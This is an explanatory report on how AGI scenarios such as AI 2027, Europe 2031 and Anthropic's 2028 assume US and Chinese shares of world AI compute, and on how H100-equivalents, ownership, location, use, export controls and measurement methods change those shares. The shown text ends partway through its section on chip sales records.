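# US and Chinese shares of world AI compute: what AGI scenarios assume and what measurements show

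## What a national share of AI compute is, and why AGI scenarios assume one

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips suited to training and running artificial intelligence models. A national share is one country's percentage of the world total. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, often assume a share for the United States and for China, where most of the leading developers are. In AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, China's share stays at about 12%. Other figures for China go as low as just over 5%, and they differ partly because people count different things.

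### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding those numbers. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another's results, so a processor can do thousands of them at once. Ordinary processors are good at long chains of varied instructions. An AI chip, or accelerator, gives up some of that flexibility to fit many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend are all AI chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an introduction by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

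The same chips do several jobs. Training sets the model's numbers. Research experiments are the test runs that tell developers which training methods work. Deployment means running the finished model for users. Chips that finish a training run one day can serve customers the next, so a developer is always dividing up one pool. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to AI 2027, estimated how a leading American company divided its pool in 2024 and guessed how it would do so at the end of 2027, when in the scenario AI systems do most of the research:

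| Use of the company's compute | 2024 | Late 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

The combined share of the compute pool used for experiments and AI researchers rises from 5% to 41%. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, and the exact percentages matter less than how freely compute can move between uses. It can't move entirely freely, because a single large training run needs chips with fast connections between them, and some chips are better suited to running models than training them. Still, total compute is the best single measure of what a developer or a country could choose to do.

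### Why a scenario about two rivals needs a split

A forecast of overall AI progress can use the world's total compute, but a forecast of a race between countries also needs each country's share to estimate how fast each would progress. If two countries know the same methods and divide their compute in the same way, the one with a sixth of its rival's compute can run a sixth as many AI researchers and a sixth as many experiments. Forecasters must also assume how much this would slow that country's progress, because six times the experiments probably do not bring six times the progress. Access to American compute also affects the outcome in the two scenarios for the US and China in 2028 from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

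Chinese developers keep releasing strong models on much less hardware, but the shortage still limits how many developers can work at the frontier and how widely they can deploy what they make. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still turn out one flagship product, but it has trouble turning out many products or selling them everywhere. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with a small total can match them on one model by putting a larger fraction into it.

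If this is right, a national share is a poor guide to which country has the best model this year, but a better guide to which could run a very large automated research effort. How much of a country's compute a single developer or project can use would also matter. In AI 2027, China's share hardly changes, but most of its compute ends up in a single national effort.

The RAND commentary also shows how loosely people use these figures. Its chart gives the United States 77% of the world's compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1, but its text puts the American advantage at roughly ten times.

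### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A plain count of chips mixes fast ones with slow ones. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's rated arithmetic speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in late 2022:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's rated speed ÷ H100's rated speed)

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits), and Nvidia's later B200 performs about 2,500 trillion. One B200 is therefore about 2.5 H100e, and 100,000 B200s are about 250,000 H100e. The older Nvidia A100 performs about 310 trillion, so 100,000 A100s are about 31,000 H100e. Two data centres with the same number of chips can thus differ eightfold in compute. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) applies the same conversion to actual shipments. One entry in its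 dataset converts 147,645 A100s from early 2022 into 46,554 H100e.

Definitions vary slightly. You et al. compare peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, while Dean uses a rating that multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. The two methods usually give similar results, because halving the precision roughly doubles the speed of the H100 and most chips compared with it. Dean also leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100.

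The unit measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold.

Converting chip counts to computing power matters a great deal for national shares. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何映辰, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because China relies more on slower chips.

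### Stock and flow

Stock is all the compute that exists at a given date, and flow is the compute that chipmakers add over a period. A country's share of the stock can be very different from its share of the flow.

Suppose the world has 10 million H100e on 1 January, and one country has 1.5 million of them, or 15%. During the year chipmakers deliver another 20 million, of which this country gets 1 million, or 5%. On 31 December it has 2.5 million out of 30 million, a little over 8%, so its share has nearly halved even though its compute has grown by two thirds. Someone could correctly quote 15%, 5% or 8% for the same country in the same year, depending on whether they meant its share of the compute in place at the start of the year, of the year's deliveries, or of the compute in place at the end.

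The distinction between stock and flow matters more for AI compute than for slow-growing industries, where one year's output barely changes the total. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of everything installed. The flow has grown more slowly of late. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two rates are compatible, since Emberson's period includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate, and chips less than a year old will still make up about 60% of the total.

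A country's share of the stock of AI compute can go out of date within a year or two, and a forecast of that share depends mostly on chips that haven't been made yet. Dean projects a world stock of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, 60 million of them made that year.

The American share also differs between stock and flow. 何映辰 reports that the United States acquired 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, but 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. The 72% is close to the American share of the stock, because chips from before 2022 add little to today's total. If the United States keeps acquiring 78% of new compute, its share of the stock will rise towards that figure.

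### Ownership, location and use

Imagine a world with 1 million H100e. American firms own 800,000, which stand in the United States and do work for American developers. Chinese firms own 100,000, which stand in China and do work for Chinese developers. An American cloud company owns the last 100,000, keeps them in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. The national shares depend on the question:

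| Counted by | United States | China | Malaysia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership (who owns the chips) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Location (where they stand) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Use (who runs work on them) | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The American advantage over China is nine to one by ownership and four to one by use.

Much of the industry rents its compute, both within countries and between them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that it covers ownership, not usage, since most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they train and run them on. OpenAI, for example, gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

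The same problem arises in the rest of the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the activity takes place. It links firms headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. For Vietnam, the counts are one by headquarters and four by location. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection is enough to establish government control. This also applies to the data centre in Malaysia, where the US government has some power over the owner, the Malaysian government has some power over the building, and the Chinese developer keeps its access only as long as both allow it.

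Two Epoch AI estimates for China illustrate the difference between counting compute by owner and by location. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a count by location, drawn from customs records and estimates of Chinese production, in which about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China. The estimates also differ in period and method, so the gap is not purely one of definition, but both figures could be correct.

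The compute each country uses is the natural measure for a scenario about research speed, because rented chips run experiments as well as owned ones. The location and ownership of the chips matter more when the scenario reaches a crisis in which one government tries to cut off the other's access to compute.

### Export controls and the four supply channels

US export controls are rules that forbid the sale to China of certain AI chips, components and chipmaking machines, or require a licence for it. They have covered advanced AI chips broadly since October 2022, and Washington has tightened and loosened them several times since. Because of them, Chinese developers get their compute through four supply channels:

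- Legal imports are chips that foreign companies such as Nvidia sell to Chinese customers within the rules of the day.
- Domestic production means chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers, including those with foreign parts. RAND describes how TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made processor dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company in breach of the controls. Those dies belong in this channel, and anyone who also enters them under smuggling counts them twice.
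- Smuggling brings finished chips into China in violation of the controls, often by way of third countries.
- Rental abroad gives Chinese companies the use of chips that stand in other countries.

China's share by use is the sum of the four, minus any chips no longer in service, divided by the world stock. Smuggled chips are already in the world total because Nvidia or another designer sold them, so counting them for China raises its figure and lowers another country's without changing the total. Rented chips must likewise be subtracted from the figure for the country whose companies would otherwise be using them.

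Some channels are also easier to measure than others. Company accounts and analysts' estimates give a fair idea of legal sales and Huawei's output, but smuggled sales go unreported and most rental contracts are private. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% excludes smuggled chips and compute rented offshore, so it is a low estimate of the compute Chinese developers can use.

### The order of the check

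Testing a scenario's assumed split takes six steps, and the order matters because each step needs the result of the one before.

1. Read the assumption: find the percentage, its date, and whether it refers to ownership, location or use.
2. Choose a measure that matches it, and a source of data for that measure.
3. Count each of the four channels in H100e, with a range for the ones that leave few records.
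4. Adjust for concentration, since a race between two projects depends on what each project can use.
5. Compare the result with the scenario's figure for the same date.
6. Project both countries' stocks forward to the scenario's end date, working from the flow of new chips.

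## Reading the assumed split out of a scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which companies and governments race to build AI that outdoes people at everything. Its chip numbers are in a hardware supplement by Dean, one of the five authors. He estimated how much AI compute the world would have each year, divided it among the companies that would own it, and then worked out who would use it. In his estimates, China owns 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 and uses 13%. Elsewhere the same group puts China's share at 12%, 14% and 15%. Testing the assumption first requires knowing where each number comes from.

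### The world stock

Dean calculated each year's output by multiplying the area of AI chips that factories would make, measured in H100-sized chips, by the chips' average speed per unit of area.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip area made (H100-sized chips) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
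| Compute made in the year (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock at year-end (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

For 2027, 25 million times 2.4 is 60 million H100e, which brings the stock from 40 million to 100 million. The stock in earlier years is slightly less than a simple sum (8.5 million plus 11 million is 19.5 million, but the table has 18 million), presumably because he assumes a chip lasts about four years.

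Two trends produce these numbers. Speed per unit of chip area grows about 1.35-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's historical trend. Chip area grows about 1.65-fold a year, limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and sits beside the processor, and by advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Dean expected HBM and packaging capacity to double every year, then divided that growth rate by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. He did not expect a shortage of the silicon wafers that chips are cut from, since AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC in 2023. Multiplied together, the two trends give growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

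The 2027 column is a little above trend because, in the scenario, AI companies are using AI to design their own chips by then. This raises the speed figure from 2.2 to 2.4 and world production in 2027 from 55 million to 60 million H100e. Dean describes his production and ownership estimates as relatively independent of the scenario, so readers who doubt the scenario can still use them.

An error in the world total would also change the shares. If factories make far more chips than predicted and most of the extra chips go to American companies, China's share falls even if its own chip count matches the prediction.

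### From the world stock to owners

For the five biggest American buyers, Dean started from reported spending on AI servers in 2024. Microsoft, for example, spent $32 billion and got about 800,000 H100e for it, or roughly $39,000 each. Google paid about $22,000 per H100e because it designs its own chips. For 2025, he took each company's planned investment and estimated how much of it would go to AI servers. His figures for 2027 are judgements about which companies would expand fastest. He shows no comparable spending estimates for Chinese companies.

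| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | about 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| Data centres of the leading AI developer | none | 6% |
| Other American owners | 18% | 9% |
| All American owners | about 82% | 87% |
| China's four largest technology companies | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

(Amazon's share for 2024 and the American total for that year are what remains after subtracting the shares he states.)

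On this count, American owners have nine times as much compute as the four Chinese companies at the end of 2024 and eleven times as much at the end of 2027. The four companies' compute still grows about tenfold, from roughly 770,000 to 8 million H100e.

The Chinese row covers only ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Because the categories are meant to include every owner in the world, the "rest of the world" row must contain all other Chinese owners, such as the AI developer DeepSeek. It must also contain any Chinese firms outside those four that buy smuggled chips. The 8% therefore understates the total share owned by Chinese companies, which it was never meant to measure.

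### From owners to users

To estimate what Chinese developers could use in 2024, Dean added half of the compute in the "rest of the world" row to what the four companies owned:

9% + ½ × 9% = 13.5%, or about 14%

He counts half of this compute as China's because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thinks Chinese companies probably use it remotely or smuggle it into China. He gives no data for this fraction, and the result depends heavily on it. China's share would be about 11% if he counted a quarter and about 16% if he counted three quarters.

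The sum also omits chips that Chinese developers rent from American companies. If a Chinese developer rents chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, those chips are counted in one of the American rows, so adding half of the "rest of the world" row doesn't include them.

The same calculation for the end of 2027 gives a lower number than the one he states:

8% + ½ × 5% = 10.5%, against a stated 13%

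The missing 2.5 points amount to 2.5 million H100e, more than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. Dean doesn't show the calculation behind the 13%, so any written explanation would be in the spreadsheet model he links.

His text offers one hint, that smuggling to other Chinese entities makes the total compute in China significantly higher than the four companies' 8%. That would raise China's share, but those entities belong in the "rest of the world" row, which is only 5%. China would have to use every chip in that row to reach 13%, leaving none for owners in Europe, Japan or the Gulf to use themselves. Renting from American cloud companies could also make up the difference, but he doesn't mention it.

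It seems more likely that the owner and user estimates don't fully fit together. For instance, xAI owns 9% of the world's compute in 2027 and uses exactly what it owns, yet its share of use is 12%. Meta owns 9% of 100 million H100e, which should be 9 million, but the figure in the text is 7.5 million. Since there are mismatches of this size for American companies, a gap of 2.5 points for China doesn't need a special explanation. He may have decided that China's share would hold steady and kept the 2024 figure.

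A test of the scenario should check the 13% figure, the share he says Chinese developers will be using. But the components he states give only 10.5%, so a measurement of 10% or 11% would be weak evidence against the scenario.

### Why the same group gives 12%, 13%, 14% and 15%

The figures Dean gives for China's share, 14% in 2024 and around 13% in 2027, are probably the same number. The calculation for 2024 gives 13.5%, which he rounds up to 14%. For 2027 he writes that the share "stays at" around 13%, as if he had rounded it down.

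The 12% is in his summary, where he says that China keeps a roughly constant share. It may be a loose average over the whole period, or it may be the share of world compute that China uses to build AGI. He expects China to put 90% of its compute into AGI by the end of 2027, and 90% of 13% is just under 12%.

The 15% comes from *Why America Wins*, a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario. The group wrote the post to answer readers who thought *AI 2027* had underestimated China. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development, China about 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. China's figure includes smuggled chips and the Huawei chips that TSMC made.

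Next to the supplement's numbers, the 75/15/10 split looks like this:

| Count | United States | China | Rest of the world | US to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dean, by owner, end of 2024 | 82% | 9% | 9% | 9 to 1 |
| Dean, by user, end of 2024 | 68% | 14% | 18% | 5 to 1 |
| Dean, by owner, end of 2027 | 87% | 8% | 5% | 11 to 1 |
| Dean, by user, end of 2027 | 76% | 13% | 11% | 6 to 1 |
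| AI Futures Project, 2024 to 2027 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5 to 1 |

(The American shares by user are again what remains after subtracting the other two.)

The post's 2024 split matches neither of the supplement's counts for that year. China's 15% is close to the count by user, and the rest of the world's 10% is close to the count by owner. The AI Futures Project says only that countries "had" these chips, but it cites a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers that found a similar geographical breakdown, so it may be counting by location.

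These differences aren't large enough to change the scenario's plot, but they matter for testing it, because the American advantage at the end of 2027 ranges from 5:1 to 11:1 depending on how the same chips are counted. Estimates of what Chinese companies own should be compared with the 8% or 9%, and estimates of what Chinese developers can use with the 12% to 15%. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for the end of 2025 is a count by owner, so comparing it with 12% makes the scenario look further off than it was.

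### What a constant share requires

If China's share stays roughly constant while the world stock grows almost twelvefold in three years, China's compute has to grow nearly as fast. Chinese developers would go from using about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2024 (14% of the world's 8.5 million) to 13 million at the end of 2027. They would have to add almost 12 million, nearly 8 million of it in 2027 alone, which is about an eighth of the compute the world produces over the three years.

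Dean thinks China could manage this but no better, for three reasons. The United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, so China's big companies have only slightly more trouble getting chips than before. Smugglers continue to bring in significant quantities. Chinese factories make more and more chips, but these are about three years behind Nvidia's in quality.

According to the AI Futures Project, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, and its chips perform worse. To catch up, it would need extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build. The group estimates that China could be making significant amounts of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United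 States enforces the controls strictly and extends them to key equipment and components.

The post also has an argument from spending, which allows a rough check. Public reports had Chinese companies spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the group tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. If American companies spend four times as much and pay 1/1.6 of the price, they add about 6.4 times as much compute:

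4 × 1.6 = 6.4

The existing stock was split five to one between the US and China. If new chips were split 6.4 to one and the rest of the world kept getting 10% of them, China would get about 12%. Its share of the total stock would then fall slowly from 15% towards 12%, which is close enough to support "roughly constant".

Dean has world spending on AI data centres rising from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027. For the ratio to hold, Chinese companies would also need to nearly quadruple their spending and find sellers for everything they wanted to buy. Finding sellers is probably the weakest part of the assumption, because export controls limit what these companies can buy, however much they spend.

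The AI Futures Project's conclusion depends heavily on the assumed compute split. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, and the lag is that short only because China pools most of its compute in one project. The group thinks better researchers could not make up for having fewer chips, partly because discoveries about training methods leak quickly between companies and countries, and partly because researchers need compute to test ideas. In its model of AI research, a talent pool 1,000 times larger speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would make little difference. If the model is right, an error in the compute split would lead almost directly to an error in the forecast of who leads.

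### The 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project has since revised its numbers. The clearest account of the revision is second-hand, in a draft of the compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario by a different group. According to the draft, the AI Futures Project now puts 87% of the world's AI compute in the United States in 2026 and 11% in China, which leaves about 2% for everyone else. By the end of the decade the United States has 84% and China 16%. The group also lowered its estimate of the world total in 2030 from 435 gigawatts to 300. (A gigawatt, or GW, is a billion watts, and here it measures the electrical power that the chips and their data centres need.)

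The published version of the *Europe 2031* forecast leaves out the 87% and 84%, and the draft predates the AI Futures Project's publication, so the exact figures may have changed. Both versions report that the group expects China's share to rise to about 15%. A year earlier, in April 2025, the group assumed that the share would stay constant.

The revised figures are not directly comparable with the old ones, for two reasons. First, according to the draft, the AI Futures Project treats all compute built on Western technology as if it were in the United States, which leaves almost nothing for Europe or the Gulf. Second, the 11% seems to be a share of electrical power, since the forecast is in gigawatts and the draft checks it against a power-based estimate. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, so a share of power overstates China's share of computing capacity. Measured in H100e,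 the revised starting point would be nearer 5%, less than half of what the original supplement assumed for use.

The date at which the split matters has also moved. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published the group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, from 2030 to 2040.

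In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project wrote that with poor enforcement a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030, and that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s. If that later date is right, how fast China's share is rising matters more than whether it was 12% in 2027.

### Anthropic's ratio of eleven to one

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls, stops most smuggling and cuts off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, the loopholes stay open and the United States loosens some of its rules. Chinese developers use a combination of chips bought under licence, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and their models are only a few months behind.

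Anthropic doesn't give a world split for either future, but it cites an outside study's projection that the United States will have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthens its restrictions. Converting this ratio into world shares requires an assumption about how much compute other countries have. If they have 10% of the world's compute, the remaining 90% divides into 82.5% for the United States and 7.5% for China. If they have 20%, China gets 6.7%. China's share can't exceed 8.3%, which is what it would have if other countries had no compute.

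The ratio matches the one in Dean's table of owners for 2027, even though he assumes weak enforcement and the study assumes strict enforcement. The two are consistent because his count by owner leaves out most of the compute that Chinese developers rent or smuggle, and stricter controls would remove much of that same compute. The compute available to Chinese developers would then fall towards what the big Chinese companies legally own.

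The 11 applies only to the first of the two futures, so it isn't a forecast of what will happen. Anthropic gives no compute figure for the second, where China keeps up, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference between a lead of a few months and one of up to two years comes from chips. Chips don't explain all of it, because in the first future the United States also stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation.

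Anthropic has a stake in the policy. It competes with Chinese developers, has publicly accused them of distilling American models, and is asking lawmakers for the same measures that its first scenario depends on. This is more a reason to check which numbers it selected than to distrust the numbers themselves. For example, to show that the gap is widening, it cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That comparison covers only one source of Chinese compute, so it understates what is available to a Chinese developer that trains on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

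### Europe 2031 and the choice of unit

In the forecast published for *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, June 2026), world AI compute grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Growth slows from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold as the supply of lithography machines becomes the main limit. China's share rises from about 11% to 15%. Europe's share starts and ends at about 5%, rising briefly to 8% in 2028, and other countries reach 11%. That leaves the United States with a little under 70% in 2031.

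The 30 GW is about twice what Dean had expected for the end of 2025. The two figures may not cover exactly the same equipment, but given the difference, his world total could be wrong as well as his shares.

In *Europe 2031*, Juijn and colleagues take their starting figure for China from Epoch AI's data on who owns chips, but their figure for Europe from a list of data centres located there. A data centre in Norway that belongs to an American company therefore counts as European, and one in Malaysia full of Chinese-owned chips would probably count twice, for China and for the rest of the world. Mixing the two methods likely has little effect on China's share, but it greatly lowers the American share, which explains most of the disagreement with the AI Futures Project's revised numbers. Both forecasts give China about 15% or 16% around 2030, but the AI Futures Project gives the United States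 84%, while *Europe 2031* gives it just under 70%. The difference of about 15 points almost exactly equals the share of compute that *Europe 2031* places in Europe and other countries.

The forecast's unit matters more for China. Juijn and colleagues point out that China's share is 11.5% in gigawatts and only about 5% in H100e. They prefer gigawatts because policymakers have to plan for electricity, and because their main interest is in Europe and the United States, which use the same chips. Those are good reasons for a scenario about Europe, but anyone borrowing the 15% for a scenario about China should convert it first:

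share of H100e = s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

Here s is China's share of power, and r is how many times more power China's chips need per H100e than everyone else's. China's current shares of 11.5% of power and 5% of compute imply that r is about 2.5. If r stays the same, a 15% share of power in 2031 would give China about 7% of the world's compute. If Chinese chips become more efficient relative to American ones, its share would be higher, reaching 15% only if the efficiency gap disappeared.

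A Chinese share of "about 15%" can mean different things. *Why America Wins* uses the figure for advanced chips in 2024, while *Europe 2031* uses it for electricity in 2031. China's share of computing power in the second scenario might be half as large.

Juijn and colleagues don't state an assumption about export controls in their compute forecast, but they say in their alternative future that China is actively separating its chip supply from the West's. In that future, Europe triples its share to 15% by attracting American companies and obtaining more American-made chips. Nearly all of the gain comes from the United States, which loses about 9 points, and from countries such as the Gulf states. China loses only about 1.5 points, because by then it depends less on chips that Europe could outbid it for.

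US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar figure in September 2026, saying that the United States would have 80% of global computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026). This falls between Dean's figures for the end of 2027, which are 76% by user and 87% by owner, so it would fit one or the other of the scenario's assumptions, depending on which measure Bessent meant.

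Of the scenarios in the table, only *AI 2027* states the split, the unit and the type of count clearly enough to compare directly with a measurement.

| Scenario | Date | Split | What the figure counts | Unit | Target year | Assumption about controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, by owner | April 2025 | US 87%, China's four largest companies 8%, rest 5% | Ownership | H100e | End of 2027 | Enforcement stays weak |
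| *AI 2027*, by user | April 2025 | US about 76%, China 13%, rest 11% | Use | H100e | End of 2027 | Enforcement stays weak and smuggling continues |
| *Why America Wins* | After April 2025 | US 75%, China 15%, rest 10% | Unclear, possibly location | Advanced AI chips | 2024, unchanged through 2027 | Smuggling succeeds about as often as before |
| AI Futures Project's revision, as reported in a draft | 2026 | US 84%, China 16% | All Western compute counts as American | Probably GW | End of the decade | Not stated |
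| Anthropic's *2028*, first future | May 2026 | US 11 times China, no world split | Access to compute | Not stated | 2028 | Controls tighten |
| Anthropic's *2028*, second future | May 2026 | No figure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2028 | Loopholes stay open and some rules loosen |
| *Europe 2031* | June 2026 | US just under 70%, China 15%, Europe 5%, rest 11% | Ownership for China, location for Europe, remainder for the US | GW | 2031 | Not stated, but China relies less on Western chips |

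## Choosing a measure: cluster surveys, sales records and customs data

Researchers estimate national shares of AI compute in three main ways. They add up the large computing sites they can find, work out who bought the chips that chipmakers sold, or follow shipments of chips across borders. The results for China range from about 5% to 15%:

| Method | What it counts | Date | United States | China |
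| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster survey | Large AI computing sites, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Sales and ownership records | Chips sold, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for the five largest owners alone | just over 5% |
| Customs records | Compute added since 2022, by location | Mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% |

Epoch AI contributed to all three estimates, so they aren't fully independent checks on one another. But they rely on different evidence about where the chips went and are prone to different errors.

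### Surveys of large computing sites

The 75% figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a survey of groups of AI chips on a single campus that could train large models. The survey included a system only if, when it started running, it had at least 1% of the computing speed of the world's fastest. In March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 similar chips.

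Pilz and colleagues looked for these systems with automated Google searches, manual searches and existing lists. Their main sources were company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and a database of notable AI models. For each system, they recorded its location and the type and number of its chips, then multiplied the number by the chips' rated speed. They added up the results for 470 systems by country to get the national shares. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gives the same shares for May 2025.

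The survey covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute. It can still give the right shares if it includes the same fraction of each country's compute, and Pilz and colleagues think their sample is broadly representative. But the result is sensitive to small differences in coverage. China's true share would be about 21% if the survey found 15% of everyone else's compute and only 10% of China's, and about 10% if those coverage rates were reversed.

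The dataset may miss more in China because of secrecy. For example, a company with smuggled Nvidia chips is unlikely to disclose them. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted the same dataset, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. Pilz and colleagues agree that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but they don't think this has affected the dataset's coverage.

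But the survey also misses most American compute, so a lower bound on China's compute isn't a lower bound on its share. The survey covers Google's TPUs especially poorly because Google says little publicly about where it installs them. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so this gap could considerably lower the measured American share and raise China's.

Selective disclosure also affects which Chinese sites are in the sample. A local government that has paid for a new computing centre has good reason to publicise it, while a company that trains frontier models may prefer to say nothing. The survey could therefore be about right on China's total compute and still be a poor guide to how much its best developers have.

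A single large site can noticeably shift the national shares in a sample this small. If the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, as Dean estimated, the survey would cover between 850,000 and 1.7 million. Colossus alone would be 12% to 24% of that, roughly as much as all Chinese sites combined. The shares also depend on which systems are counted. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a set of charts drawn from the same dataset, includes 482 existing clusters and gives the United States 77.6% and China 10.8%.

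People who repeat the 75% figure often drop these qualifications. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, presents it as the share of global frontier AI compute that the United States "currently controls". The survey measured where the chips in a sample were located almost a year earlier.

### Rankings that include planned sites

Epoch AI's public table of clusters lists planned sites alongside existing ones. The second phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, is listed at 20 million H100e, about as much AI compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025. This figure is a very rough conversion from the campus's stated power capacity. A rumoured Meta campus, which the table marks as unlikely, is listed at the same figure.

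Some entries also overlap. The 2.5 million H100e planned for the second phase of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project, are part of the same Abu Dhabi campus. A data centre in Abilene, Texas, has a separate entry for each phase, and the second entry seems to include the chips from the first phase.

Adding up the table by country, including sites that don't exist yet, would probably put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, far ahead of China. China would rank low partly because so few of its plans are public, which is why the Federal Reserve left it out of its chart of planned clusters. The table has a column showing whether each site exists yet, so planned sites are easy to exclude.

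Counting sites is also misleading. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the more than 60 very large data centres operating or under construction in July 2026 are in China. That is about 5% of the sites, but it isn't a share of compute, because the sites differ so much in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest site in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

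### Sales and ownership records

The second method starts from chipmakers' financial accounts. Suppose Nvidia earns $30 billion in a quarter from a chip that sells for $30,000. It has sold a million chips, and if each is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, those sales add 2.5 million H100e to the world's stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses calculations like this, along with analysts' estimates and press reports, to track the largest chip designers.

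The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because the company publishes its revenue from AI chips and has disclosed how many of its recent chips it shipped. The figures for Amazon's Trainium are the least reliable, because known Trainium data centres set a minimum but the central estimate relies on indirect evidence. The 90% interval for a particular chip usually runs from about two thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

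The next step is to divide the chips among their owners. This is easy for Google's and Amazon's own chips, because until recently both companies kept all of them. Nvidia's customers are harder to identify, because Nvidia says only that its four or five largest customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's statements or spending.

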